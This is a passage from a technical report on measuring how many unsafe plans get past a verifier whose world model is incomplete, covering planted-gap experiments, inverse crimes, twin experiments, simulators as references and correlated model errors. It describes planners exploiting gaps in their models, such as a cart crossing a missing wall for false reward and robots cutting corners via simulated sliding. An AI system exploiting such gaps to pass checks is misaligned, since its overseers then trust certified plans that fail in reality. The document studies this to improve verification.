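Random runs also tend to stay in regions that matter little for planning. For the cart, Aguilar Martín identified a region that 40 random runs cover densely enough to limit the error of any reasonably smooth model. Only 1.9% of the exploited planner's queries to its model fell in that region. Even there, the error limit does not apply to abrupt changes such as a wall.

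Exploitation also depended on the planner. A second planner used the cross-entropy method, which samples plans, keeps the best, and samples again near those. Its loss from the missing wall or stop was close to zero in all eleven cart and pendulum settings. With the wall at 8, about 7.7% of the first planner's imagined paths crossed the missing wall, compared with 0.0014% of the second planner's. The second planner's loss was small because it rarely searched far enough to find the false reward, not because it had better information about the wall. It could miss a real reward for the same reason.

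A count of zero can therefore mean that none of the planner's candidate plans involved the deleted rule. Aguilar Martín notes that this can happen by accident. If the planner chooses each action in a candidate sequence independently, the imagined cart jitters around its starting point and never gets near the wall, so the complete and incomplete models rank all plans identically. An experimenter should record how often the candidates involve the deleted rule, and should not be reassured by a zero if they never do.

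### A control with nothing missing

If V is complete, the count should be zero. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which this holds by design, because one program serves as both the environment and the planner's model. The dynamics then add no error to a plan, and any remaining errors lie in the specification or in how the system turns observations into the program's variables. In tests against hand-written worlds, the generated programs were exactly right in all 24 runs of 20 steps, while a language model that predicted each step directly made at least one error in every run.

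Aguilar Martín measured how well a planner does with such a model. In the board game, programs written from the complete rules had a play cost of 0.024, so the planner played almost as well with them as with the true model. On the cart, all 40 such programs matched the true model. A planted-gap experiment should first run this control, with nothing removed from V. If certified plans still fail in R, the likely cause is a bug in the translation of plans, the verifier or the scoring.

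### Adapting the design to proofs

All these results have two limits. First, "verified" in these papers means that a program passed checks on sampled data or in test runs, not that anyone proved a plan safe. Schwoebel and colleagues make this distinction explicit, and when a small language model wrote the programs, their checks accepted every one even though none handled all of its world's rules correctly. Second, the harm in Aguilar Martín's experiments is lost games or lost reward. The experiments had no safety rules, so driving into the wall did not break one.

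Counting undetected unsafe plans requires a specification that V and R can both evaluate and that the deleted rule affects. For Aguilar Martín's cart, "do not touch the wall" fails because V has no wall. V can evaluate "stay to the left of position 8", but the verifier would then reject every plan that crosses the missing wall, so deleting the wall would let no unsafe plans through.

A specification that limits sudden stops would work. With the paper's settings, the motor and drag together cannot change the cart's speed by more than 0.6 in one time step. If the specification allows a change of up to 1 per step, every plan satisfies it in V, and the verifier can certify them all. In the complete model, the wall stops the cart within one step, so any plan that makes the cart hit the wall at a speed above 1 is unsafe but undetected.

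The choice of what to delete depends on how V works. Deleting ice from a model that predicts a single outcome makes the model too optimistic, which is what the experiment needs. But in a cautious model that allows a range of outcomes, some rules restrict that range, and deleting one of them makes the model more cautious. The verifier then certifies fewer plans, and none of them are unsafe. If V allows any braking power from 1 to 4 m/s², the experimenter has to create the gap by narrowing the range, perhaps to between 3 and 4.

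Apart from the deleted rule, the two models should be identical. Aguilar Martín checked that the cart's two models gave exactly the same numbers in runs that never touched the wall. Leftovers in V, such as an unused variable called "ice_factor", could reveal the deleted rule to a planner that reads the code. A planner built on a language model may infer the rule even without leftovers, since most descriptions of cold stores mention ice. For the board game, Aguilar Martín chose a game published after the language model's training data ended, and confirmed that the language model could not produce its rules.

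The same verifier can then check the certified plans against the complete model. It may prove a plan safe, find a counterexample, or run out of time. Only a counterexample shows that a plan is unsafe, so the experimenter should report undecided plans separately. The count is exact only if no plans are undecided. If a plan is a fixed list of commands and the complete model has no randomness, running the plan once in that model shows whether it is safe.

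Scoring whole plans is also better than looking only for the planted gap. In the pendulum task, an automatic check looked for the missing stop where the true stop was. It passed four programs that had the true stop but also an imaginary one on the other side. Aguilar Martín found the extra stops by other means, including a check over a wider grid of positions.

### The inverse crime

Other fields have long used synthetic truths and have learned to distrust some of the results. Solving an inverse problem means working backward from measurements to their cause, for example from a reflected wave to the position of a mirror. Researchers commit an "inverse crime" when they test a method on synthetic data generated by the same model that the method uses to interpret the data. *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2018) attributes the term to a textbook by Colton and Kress. They warned that this practice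 makes the problem trivial, and they wanted the data to come from a solver with "no connection" to the one under test.

The planted-gap design comes close to committing this crime on purpose, because V and R share every equation except the deleted rule. If both have the wrong value for the grip of the cart's tires, testing plans won't reveal the error, and the count will differ from the count in a real warehouse.

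Changing the numerical details of R does not solve this. *Asteroid models from generalised projections* (2020) warns that the inverse crime produces overconfident results and that a different grid is not enough to avoid it. The noise, the way the surface scatters light and the representation of the surface should also differ. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, which covers reconstructing electrical conductivity, recommends generating data with an independent model, or at least with a much finer grid that does not simply subdivide the original one.

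Researchers still often vary only the numerics. *AdjointFlow* (2026) trains a method for one wave-imaging problem on data from an eighth-order numerical scheme and tests it on data from fourth- and sixth-order schemes. These schemes differ in how closely they approximate the equations, but the equations are the same. For the cart, this would be like running R with a different time step while keeping the wrong tire grip.

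Wirgin defends, as a diagnostic tool, the inverse crime of using the same model to generate and interpret data. A single reflected wave fits infinitely many mirror positions because the wave repeats at regular intervals. When only one model is used, a wrong answer must come from an ambiguity in the problem rather than a mismatch between models. Measuring at a second frequency then singles out the true position. The planted-gap design has the same advantage, because if V and R differ in only one rule, that rule must be responsible for every certified plan that fails in R.

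### Identical and fraternal twins

Weather and ocean forecasters make a similar choice when they test data assimilation, which combines observations with a model to estimate the current state of the sea or atmosphere. *Application of Continuous Data Assimilation in High-Resolution Ocean Modeling* (2023) describes the standard "identical twin" experiment. One simulation serves as the truth and supplies artificial observations. A second simulation uses the same model but starts from a different state, and the researchers measure how well the observations bring it to the truth. In a "fraternal twin" experiment, the two simulations have different physics.

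Weather forecasters use a simulated truth, which they call a nature run, for the same reason one is useful for counting unsafe plans. *Evaluation of adjoint based observation impacts as a function of forecast length*, a NASA study, points out that errors in short-term forecasts are hard to calculate because there is no truly independent dataset to check them against. A nature run is complete and correct by definition.

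The realism of the constructed truth still matters. *On methods for assessment of the value of observations* (Hu, 2025) lists generating and validating nature runs among the directions for future research. According to *Evaluation of nonidentical versus identical twin approaches for observation impact assessments* (Yu, Fennel and colleagues, 2019), atmospheric scientists already knew that identical twins give biased estimates of how much an observation helps, but ocean modelers underappreciated the problem. In the Gulf of Mexico, identical twins overstated the benefit of satellite observations and understated the benefit of temperature and salinity measurements taken at different depths.

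In the Gulf of Mexico, the errors went in opposite directions for two kinds of observation, so a comparison between them would have been misleading too. This matters because a common defense of synthetic tests is that comparisons hold up even when the absolute numbers do not. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) acknowledges that it arguably committed the inverse crime by generating its training and test images with the same process. It argues that the ranking of the methods should survive a change in that process, and the ranking did survive when it varied the amount of blur. A ranking of planners might not survive a change to R, so this needs to be tested.

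An experimenter can start with identical twins and then make R a fraternal twin by changing its tire grip and brake delay as well as including the ice missing from the verified model. The count of unsafe plans is still exact for that R. The experimenter can then run the same plans in the altered R without the ice. If a plan is unsafe only when the ice is present, its failure is due at least in part to the planted gap. If a strong planner still has more of these failures than a weak one across several versions of R, the difference is less likely to be an artifact of the physics R shares with the verified model.

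### Gaps that nobody thought of

The main objection to this design is that an experimenter can plant only the gaps they think of, and the errors that matter most in a real V may be ones nobody has thought of. The count therefore can't be used to estimate how many unsafe plans a real V lets through.

The play cost of 0.091 shows that a harmful gap can pass a test, but not how common such gaps are, because Aguilar Martín chose the tiebreak after searching for a rule that random players rarely trigger and competent ones often do. Six rules tried first, across Connect Four and the chess-like game, did not fit, because those that affected a planner's results also came up often in random play. When language models wrote programs for three small games from complete rules, Aguilar Martín found almost no difference between the programs' accuracy on random games and on the states that planners visited.

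Results for one kind of gap also don't generalize to others. Aguilar Martín compared the missing wall with other errors in the cart's model. In the table, a loss of 1 means the planner did no better than random actions, and a negative loss means it did better with the wrong model than with the right one.

| Error in the cart's model | Share of 300 acceptance tests passed | Loss from planning with it |
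|---|---|---|
| Wall at position 8 missing | 66.7% | 1.03 |
| Wall at position 4 missing | 0.3% | 1.03 |
| Drag 3% too high | 99.7% | 0 |
| Drag twice its true value | None | 0 |
| Small, smooth patch of extra drag missing | None | 0 |
| Larger smooth patch of extra drag missing | None | −0.75 |

Of the planted errors, only the distant missing wall both passed the test often and did serious harm. Model errors would seem harmless to someone who planted only drag errors and harmful to someone who planted only wall errors.

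An experimenter could depend less on their own imagination by deleting each rule of the complete model in turn, or by letting an outsider choose which rule to delete. They could also delete rules that engineers added to real models only after an accident or a bug report, since those are gaps that people actually left. With all of these methods, the deleted rules are still limited to what people know now.

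A better reply to the objection is that the design can measure how exploitation grows with search, even if the planted gap is not typical. Suppose the warehouse has 200 routes, and the one with unrecorded ice looks fastest in V. A planner that draws k routes at random and keeps the fastest ends up on the ice with probability 1 − (199/200)^k, which is 22% for 50 draws and more than 99% for 1,000. If a real planner ends up on the ice 60% of the time after trying only 50 routes, its search is finding the gap much faster than chance would. The cause might be that the search follows V's predicted rewards, or that the planner represents the error. A single planted gap can reveal this, though the experimenter should repeat the test with gaps of different rarity.

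The danger formula still describes the stage before certification, when engineers drive random routes to check V and may notice the missing ice. It no longer describes certification itself, because the verifier will certify the icy route every time. With 40 test drives, the engineers miss the ice 82% of the time. If they correct V whenever they find the ice, the cart ends up on unrecorded ice 0.82 × 22% = 18% of the time with a planner that draws 50 routes, and 81% of the time with one that draws 1,000. With 400 test drives, those figures fall to 3% and 13%. A testing program that is adequate for one planner can therefore be far too small for a stronger one, even though V has not changed.

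Aguilar Martín's main comparisons keep search effort fixed, at 600 simulated games per move in the board game, so they show that planners exploit gaps but not how quickly exploitation grows with more search. Tian and colleagues come closer to measuring that growth because they recorded plans that got worse after further rounds of search, but their learned models had many unknown errors and failure meant missing a goal. Repeating their procedure with one planted gap, a prover and a safety specification would directly measure how exploitation grows with search effort.

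## Using a higher-fidelity simulator as the reference

Planting gaps cannot uncover errors that nobody has thought of. To find those, R needs information about the real world that V lacks, and a more detailed simulator may have it. A simulator can also check thousands of certified plans overnight without damaging a cart. But it can be wrong, unlike the complete model in a planted-gap experiment.

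### Fidelity depends on the question

A common choice of V for a car is the kinematic bicycle model. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and assumes each rolls exactly where it points. If the front wheel turns by an angle δ and the axles are a distance L apart, the car follows a circle of radius L/tan δ at any speed. With L at 2.7 meters and δ at 10 degrees, the radius is about 15 meters. A full vehicle-dynamics simulator also computes the forces on each tire and the shift of weight in a turn, and often simulates cameras and other sensors.

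At 5 m/s, this turn requires a sideways acceleration of 1.6 m/s², and the two models predict nearly the same motion. At 15 m/s, it requires almost 15 m/s², but ordinary tires on a dry road can supply only about 9 m/s². The car still makes the turn in the bicycle model, but in the detailed simulator it slides wide, as a real car would.

The bicycle model can be more accurate than a higher-fidelity simulator near a standstill, such as when parking, because many tire models calculate the sideways force from the ratio of sideways to forward speed, which becomes unstable as the forward speed approaches zero. Simulated cameras matter a great deal for a policy that steers using camera images, but they make no difference to a plan that is a fixed list of steering and braking commands.

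It makes little sense to call one simulator more faithful than another without saying which properties it represents more accurately. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) define fidelity in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* as how accurately a model represents selected properties of the real system. They mapped 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving tests. Only 61 reported measurements from more than one of four areas: sensing, the driving system's behavior, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study that makes camera images more realistic may therefore reveal little about whether the simulator correctly predicts crashes.

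The National Academies' *Model Validation and Prediction* adds that a model's intended use determines how much error is tolerable. For the cart, the relevant error is in the stopping distance, and the tolerance is the margin the plan leaves. An R accurate to within 20 centimeters is good enough for a plan with a meter to spare but not for one with 5 centimeters.

A more detailed simulator also has more parameters that can be wrong. The bicycle model needs little more than the distance between the axles. A dynamic model needs the car's mass and how it is distributed, the stiffness of the tires, and the friction of the road, and someone has to measure or guess each of these. If the guesses are poor, R may be less accurate than V.

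### Checking the simulator before using it

*A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing* (Roy and Oberkampf, 2011) divides the sources of error in a simulation into three groups: the inputs, the numerical approximations, and the form of the model, meaning everything its equations assume or leave out. Engineers check the numerical part separately and call this verification, which is unrelated to the verifier that certifies plans. Romero's *On Model Validation and Extrapolation for Best-Estimate-Plus-Uncertainty Predictions* describes the two halves of this numerical check as "code-centric" and "application-centric."

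Code verification tests whether the program solves its equations correctly, usually on a problem with a known answer. The cart that brakes at 4 m/s² from 4 m/s should stop in exactly 2 meters. If R advances in steps of 0.1 seconds and updates the cart's position before its speed, it gives 2.2 meters. With steps of 0.05 seconds it gives 2.1, and with 0.025 it gives 2.05. The answers approach the correct value as the steps shrink. If they approached 2.3 instead, there would be a bug.

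Solution verification estimates the numerical error in the run of interest, whose exact answer is unknown. The usual method is to repeat the run with smaller steps and see how much the result changes. For a plan at 4.8 m/s, the true stopping distance on V's dry floor is 2.88 meters, but R with steps of 0.1 seconds gives 3.12. The obstacle is 3 meters away, so R predicts a false collision. A program that updates the speed before the position underestimates the distance instead. If the real brakes deliver only 3.7 m/s², the cart needs 3.11 meters and hits the obstacle, but this program gives 2.87 and passes the plan. Roy and Oberkampf compare numerical errors to the bias of a measuring instrument rather than to random noise, so judging more plans will not average them out.

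Roy and Oberkampf use "validation" only for comparing a simulator with physical measurements, so agreement between two simulators does not validate either one. Their framework also extrapolates the measured disagreement to untested conditions.

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) turns these ideas into 43 requirements, which state what engineers must do and report but not how to do it. The 2024 revision split a single credibility assessment into one for the model's capability, including its data, verification and validation, and one for the results of a particular use, including the quality of the inputs and how robust the results are. Someone counting unsafe plans can do the first assessment once for R but needs to repeat the second for each planner, because a stronger planner submits different plans.

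### Plans outside the validated range

*Predictions Outside the Validation Domain*, from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, defines the validation domain as the conditions at which people have compared the simulator with experiments, plus the region they enclose. Inside it, analysts assume that the error at a new point is similar to the error at nearby tested points. Farther outside it, the largest unknown soon becomes whether the model's equations still hold.

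Space shuttle engineers, for example, used a program called Crater to predict damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Within its validated limits, Crater tended to overestimate the damage. After foam struck Columbia during its launch in January 2003, an engineer applied Crater to a piece 400 times larger than any it had been validated for. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick. Engineers discounted this partly because Crater usually overestimated, but nobody had checked whether it still did so for foam of that size. Columbia broke up on its return, and the accident investigation's findings helped shape NASA's standard.

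Optimized plans tend to end up in the same position. A planner that maximizes speed subject to limits usually produces plans that reach one of those limits, whereas validation tests mostly cover ordinary operation. The planner may also combine conditions that engineers only tested separately. If they tested the cart at up to 4 m/s with light loads and at up to 2 m/s with heavy ones, a heavy cart at 3.8 m/s is within the tested ranges of speed and load but far from every test.

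Testing each variable separately is therefore not enough. Measuring how far each plan is from the nearest validation run, using all the quantities that affect the outcome, is better. These should include quantities that R computes along the way, such as tire temperature and slip, because an ordinary command can produce an unusual state. The experimenter should set the maximum allowed distance before seeing R's results.

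The next check is whether the verdict stays the same across R's known uncertainty. Suppose the brake measurements allow any deceleration from 3.7 to 4.1 m/s². At 4 m/s the cart stops within 2.16 meters whatever the true value, so the plan is safe. At 4.8 m/s the stopping distance ranges from 2.81 to 3.11 meters, so we can't tell from R whether the plan is safe.

Extrapolation can help if the error follows a pattern. If R's stopping distances are too short by 4.5 centimeters at 2 m/s, 10 at 3 m/s and 18 at 4 m/s, the error is growing with the square of the speed and should be about 26 centimeters at 4.8 m/s. A plan that stops after 2.8 meters in R would then hit the obstacle in reality. However, we can't tell from a trend measured at lower speeds that the wheels start to skid at 4.5 m/s. Roy and Oberkampf acknowledge that very large extrapolations can introduce errors that are hard to identify.

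R should therefore have three verdicts: safe, unsafe, and undecided. If 5% of a weak planner's plans are undecided and 60% of a strong planner's are, counts based on the remaining plans are hardly comparable. Dropping the undecided plans would also discard the ones most likely to exploit V, which are good candidates for physical tests.

Simulators built from recorded drives have a particularly narrow domain. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) notes that they quickly become unrealistic once the car leaves its recorded path. A planner that looks for unusual maneuvers will leave that path almost immediately.

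### Robots that slid along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested whether navigation agents' results in a simulator also held on a robot. They set up obstacles in a laboratory, scanned the room in 3D and imported the scan into Habitat, a photorealistic simulator. They then ran nine agents through the same routes in the laboratory and in Habitat, for a total of 810 runs. The half done on the robot took about 40 hours.

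Nearly every agent succeeded almost all the time in simulation, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. The correlation between the two was only 0.18. Much of this mismatch came from how Habitat handled collisions. When a simulated robot drove into a wall, it slid along it, and the agents had learned to use this to cut corners, but the real robot stopped whenever it touched something.

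Kadian and colleagues switched off the sliding, searched for the best simulator settings, and obtained a correlation of 0.844. The correlation for a second measure, which also rewards short paths, rose from 0.603 to 0.875. They chose from 22 settings using the same nine agents they reported results for, so the correlation might be somewhat lower for new agents.

The best setting also left out random errors in the robot's movements. Kadian and colleagues had a model of these errors, based on motion-capture measurements, but adding this detail made the simulator a worse predictor. They suggest that the error model did not match the conditions in their laboratory.

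The flaw was common, which is the most worrying part for counting unsafe plans. According to Kadian and colleagues, several other simulators also let robots slide, because sliding makes the robots easier for people to control. If V and R came from two of these simulators, R would pass every plan that relied on sliding, however realistic its images were.

### The same tests in two simulators

Better graphics or physics would be easier to trust if good simulators agreed with each other. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) compared two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, by using both to test PeVi, a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. They built nearly identical scenes of a pedestrian crossing a straight road, then ran a search algorithm in each simulator to find dangerous scenarios. They counted a scenario as unsafe if PeVi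 failed to detect the pedestrian and the car hit or nearly hit them.

The search found 400 scenarios in each simulator, and Borg and colleagues reran each set in the other one.

| Where the search found the scenarios | Unsafe there | Of those, safe in the other simulator | Safe there | Of those, unsafe in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 151 (66%) | 171 | 38 (22%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 24 (10%) | 164 | 0 |

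The simulators agreed on 94% of the scenarios found in Pro-SiVIC but only 53% of those found in PreScan. The agreement rate therefore depends on the scenarios tested as well as the simulators compared. In 106 of the 151 cases that became safe, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other, which suggests that the simulators move them differently. In the other 45, they still came close, but PeVi detected the pedestrian.

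Borg and colleagues had no physical runs, so their results do not show which simulator was right. They describe PreScan as stronger in mechanics and Pro-SiVIC as stronger in sensor models, so neither has higher fidelity overall. Two such simulators may still be useful as checks on each other, as independently built models can be, but treating either as the ground truth would be arbitrary. Of the 400 scenarios found in PreScan, 229 count as unsafe in PreScan, but only 116 do in Pro-SiVIC.

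### Simulators learned from data

Many robotics and driving groups now use neural networks trained on video as simulators. The network takes the current camera images and an action and generates the next images, which the policy then responds to. Researchers usually judge such a simulator by whether policies that succeed more often in it also succeed more often in reality.

Several world models do well by that standard. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard across eight robot policies, and *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.877 with real success rates. For driving, *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) ranked six versions of a policy in the same order as real-vehicle tests did, for both hazardous lane changes and late braking. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) used more than 1,600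 real trials to check a simulator built on the Veo video model. The simulator ranked eight policies accurately but underestimated their success rates.

These high correlations across policies do not guarantee correct verdicts on individual plans, which a count requires. Suppose three policies really fail 10%, 20% and 40% of the time, but fail 5%, 10% and 20% of the time in R. The correlation is perfect, but R misses at least half of the failures.

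The size of the error can also depend on how good the policy is. *PrimeSim* (2026) compared learned simulators with a conventional one. A fine-tuned video model underestimated the success of the three strongest policies by 12 to 18 percentage points, while its average error over all eight policies was about 8 points. If R also underestimates strong planners, it will produce more false alarms for them, which could be mistaken for exploitation of V.

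Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, come closer to measuring what we need for a count. They altered successful robot actions, ran them in a conventional simulator to see which failed, and checked whether a released model's predicted value for each action fell below 0.5. If we treat values at or below 0.5 as predicting failure, their results give a sensitivity and a specificity. The last column is the factor by which R shrinks a true difference between two planners, if R is equally accurate for both.

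| Model and task set | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sensitivity + specificity − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model, goal tasks | 0.21 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Retrained on verified failures, goal tasks | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Released model, long tasks | 0.97 | 0.00 | −0.02 |

If the released model were used as R on the goal tasks, it would be expected to flag about four fewer plans from a strong planner than from a weak one, even if the strong planner produced 40 more unsafe plans. A different threshold would not help much, because the model ranked successes and failures no better than chance. On the long tasks, it caught almost every failure only by predicting failure for nearly everything. Xu and colleagues improved the model by retraining it on failures, but its specificity fell. These results are about failures to complete a task, and a model could be better or worse at predicting safety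 violations.

Learned simulators may be weakest near the point where a plan starts to fail, which is where optimized plans tend to be. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) identified 60 pairs of similar scenes between which a policy's success rate changed sharply in a conventional simulator. Seven learned simulators understated the change in 95% of comparisons. In one pair, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced success from 100% to 0% in the conventional simulator. Two learned simulators predicted a drop of 20 percentage points, one predicted no change and four predicted an improvement. Choosing pairs with large changes makes understatement more likely, but rerunning the conventional simulator reproduced the changes almost exactly.

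The Gemini Robotics Team used the Veo simulator to look for dangerous behavior in edited scenes. In one, the robot reached for a block and touched a person's hand, and in another it closed a laptop with scissors on it. The team reproduced both behaviors with real props. This suggests that some of the dangers the simulator predicts are real, but it doesn't show how many the simulator misses. Each episode lasted only eight seconds, and simulated objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

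Most of these comparisons also used policies that had not been optimized to exploit the simulator. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), for example, every test started from a configuration like those in the simulator's training data. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits an artifact. Anyone who uses a learned simulator as R should therefore measure its accuracy on plans from the strongest planner available.

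### When V and R disagree

If V rates a plan safe and R rates the same plan unsafe, they cannot both be right, but V is not necessarily the one at fault. R may be wrong, or the plan may have been translated incorrectly from one to the other. If both rate the plan safe, their agreement is reassuring only to the extent that R can catch unsafe plans of that kind. If engineers built V by simplifying R, agreement is barely reassuring because V shares R's mistakes, and disagreements would reveal only what the simplification lost.

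Suppose a plan at 4.8 m/s stops after 2.88 meters in V but needs 3.2 meters in R and hits the obstacle. The following steps should usually show whether V or R is wrong.

1. **Check the setup with a known case.** Replay a recorded real run in R. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) did this with a learned driving simulator, in which the recorded human drive completed all 90 test events. If a recorded safe stop ends in a crash, the problem is in R or the translation. Recorded crashes are worth replaying too, to see whether R misses them.
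2. **Rule out numerical error.** Halve R's time step, and repeat the run several times if R is random. If 3.2 meters drops below 3, the original verdict was an artifact.
3. **Find where the runs separate.** Compare speed, position and forces at each moment. Here, the cart might slow down less in R because its tires heat up, which V ignores.
4. **Change one component at a time.** Switch off tire heating in R. If the cart now stops after 2.88 meters, heating explains the disagreement. *RECAST* (2026) shows why this step matters: the same driving planner had different outcomes when only the rendering of other vehicles changed, so a crash could be the fault of the images.
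5. **Compare the evidence for that component.** If engineers validated R's heating model at this speed and load, V is probably wrong. If they only tested it at 2 m/s, neither model has much support.
6. **Measure the disputed quantity.** Brake the real cart from 4.8 m/s on a clear stretch of the same floor. If it needs 3.2 meters, the plan is unsafe and V is wrong. Nobody has to drive it at an obstacle to find out.

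Some cases will remain unresolved, and the experimenter should report them separately from confirmed errors in V and false alarms in R. The experimenter should also investigate a random sample of plans that both models rate safe. Investigating only disagreements would remove R's false alarms but never find the unsafe plans that R missed, so every correction would make V look safer.

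## Using independently built models as the reference

A reference can be less accurate than V overall and still catch most of V's mistakes, as long as it is right about the plans V gets wrong. Suppose V predicts the cart's stopping distance to within a centimeter on a dry floor but omits the ice by the cold store. A second team, which has never seen V, fits a crude curve to stopping distances measured for other carts on every route. The curve is often off by 10%, so it is less accurate than V nearly everywhere. But on the icy route it predicts a stopping distance of 7 to 9 meters. The cart has only 3 meters to stop, so the plan that V certified fails under the curve.

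A detailed simulator that engineers build by adding to V would start with V's floor map and pass the same unsafe plan. This is the argument for using a held-out model instead, and it depends on that model and V making different mistakes.

### The arithmetic of shared error

Suppose V and R each miss one in ten of the unsafe plans that a planner might propose, meaning that they rate those plans safe. Out of 1,000 unsafe plans, V then certifies 100. If R's misses are independent of V's, R misses 10 of those 100 and catches the other 90. If R makes exactly the same mistakes as V, it catches none of them.

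Most pairs of models fall somewhere in between. Score each unsafe plan 1 if a model misses it and 0 if not, and let φ be the correlation between V's scores and R's. The probability that both miss a plan is then

0.1 × 0.1 + φ × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09φ.

If V misses a fraction a of unsafe plans, R misses a fraction b, and their misses have correlation φ, then both miss a fraction ab + φ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)). The only unsafe plans that get certified are those V misses, so R's sensitivity is the share of those that R catches. When a and b are both 0.1, that share is 0.9 × (1 − φ).

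| Correlation between misses (φ) | Both miss | R's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.028 | 0.72 |
| 0.4 | 0.046 | 0.54 |
| 0.6 | 0.064 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.082 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0 |

R is equally accurate in every row. Someone who tested it alone would measure a miss rate of 10% and might assume that its sensitivity to unsafe plans that pass verification was also 0.9, but at a correlation of 0.4 it is only 0.54.

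A more accurate model can therefore be a worse reference. Suppose there are 1,000 unsafe plans and V certifies 100 of them. One candidate misses only 5% of the 1,000, but V certifies all 50 of those, so the candidate catches only 50 of the 100 that V certifies. Another candidate misses 20%, independently of V, so it catches about 80 of the 100. The second candidate may also raise more false alarms, so its specificity needs checking.

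### Robot controllers in a second simulator

Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, tested this idea against physical robots. A swarm is a group of small robots that cooperate on a mission, such as gathering on a black patch of floor or carrying items to a nest. An automatic design method produces their control software by trying candidates in a simulator and keeping those that score well, so the simulator corresponds to V. Ligot and Birattari collected 1,021 controllers that had already been run on real robots in seven earlier studies. They ran each controller in the simulator used to design it and in simulators that the design method had never used.

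One of these was a single second simulator that they had chosen in earlier work. It differed from the design simulator only in how much noise it added to the robots' sensors and wheels. The other option was to draw the noise settings at random, from a fixed range, for each controller. They measured the error of each prediction as

((predicted performance − real performance) / real performance)².

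An error of 1 could mean, for example, that the simulator predicted twice the real performance.

| | Design simulator | Chosen second simulator | Randomly drawn simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median error, all controllers | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Median error, neural networks | almost 26 | 1 | 1.58 |
| Median error, modular controllers | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Median error, human designs | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
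| Picked the better of two controllers | 47% | 54% | 51% |
| Average performance lost through wrong picks | 26% | 22% | 24% |

The neural networks made up about half of the controllers. Evolutionary algorithms had tuned their connections freely, while the modular methods could only combine a small set of ready-made behaviors. The networks could therefore adapt far more to quirks of the design simulator, and they typically did well there and poorly on the robots. An overestimate with an error of 26 is about six times the real performance. The second simulator's error for the networks was much smaller, though still large. Switching simulators made almost no difference for the other controllers.

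This pattern is encouraging for a count of undetected unsafe plans, because the held-out simulator helped most where optimization had done the most damage. The rankings are less encouraging, since across 43,520 pairs of controllers, none of the simulators picked the better one much more often than chance. When the two controllers came from different families, such as a neural network and a human design, the chosen simulator was right 67% of the time, compared with 51% for the design simulator. Within a family, all three simulators were right only about 45% of the time. A held-out model may therefore be more useful for comparing a weak planner with a strong one than for judging individual plans from the same planner.

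The second simulator was no closer to reality than the first. Ligot and Birattari generated 80 new controllers, half in each simulator, and ran them all on a swarm of 20 robots. Neural networks from the original simulator lost 81% of their simulated performance, and those from the second lost 86%. The modular controllers lost 29% and 25%, respectively. The second simulator had predicted better because nobody had optimized the earlier controllers against it, and it loses that advantage once somebody does. Ligot and Birattari had already shown in *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments* (2018) that performance can drop, and rankings can flip, when controllers move from one simulator to another.

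However, the second simulator relied on real-world data. Ligot and Birattari had chosen its noise settings by trial and error to reproduce an earlier experiment in which neural networks beat modular controllers in simulation but lost to them on robots. They had tuned the range for the random draws in a similar way. Their follow-up, *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, found that the drop in performance did not depend on which simulator they had picked. That supports the general idea, but it doesn't show that an arbitrary second simulator would predict reality as well as these did. Someone building R for a new kind of machine may have no physical failures to tune it with.

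Using more simulators helped at first. The median prediction from 50 random draws had an error of about 0.3, but the improvement beyond ten draws was not significant, and with 500 the rankings got worse. A simulator's accuracy had almost no correlation with how far its settings were from the original's. The difference between R and V is therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether their errors coincide.

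### What disagreement shows

Growing disagreement between V and a held-out model during a search may mean that the planner is exploiting V, but researchers in drug design have disagreed about this inference. They often train a model to predict whether a molecule will act on a biological target, then let a program search for molecules with high predicted activity. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, checked such searches with held-out models. They split each of three datasets in half and trained three models of the same type: one whose score the search optimized, a control trained on the same half with a different random seed, and a control trained on the other half. During the search, the optimized score climbed while the control scores stalled at lower values or fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search was exploiting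 biases specific to the model and its data.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, repeated the experiment and offered another explanation. They set aside a tenth of the molecules before training and added close chemical variants of them. The models already disagreed about these molecules, even though no search had produced them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the optimized score and the score from the model trained on the other half of the data grew to about 0.3 for the molecules that the first model rated highest. For one target, even molecules that scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on the first model scored below 0.2 on the other. A search would therefore widen the gap simply by finding more molecules like these.

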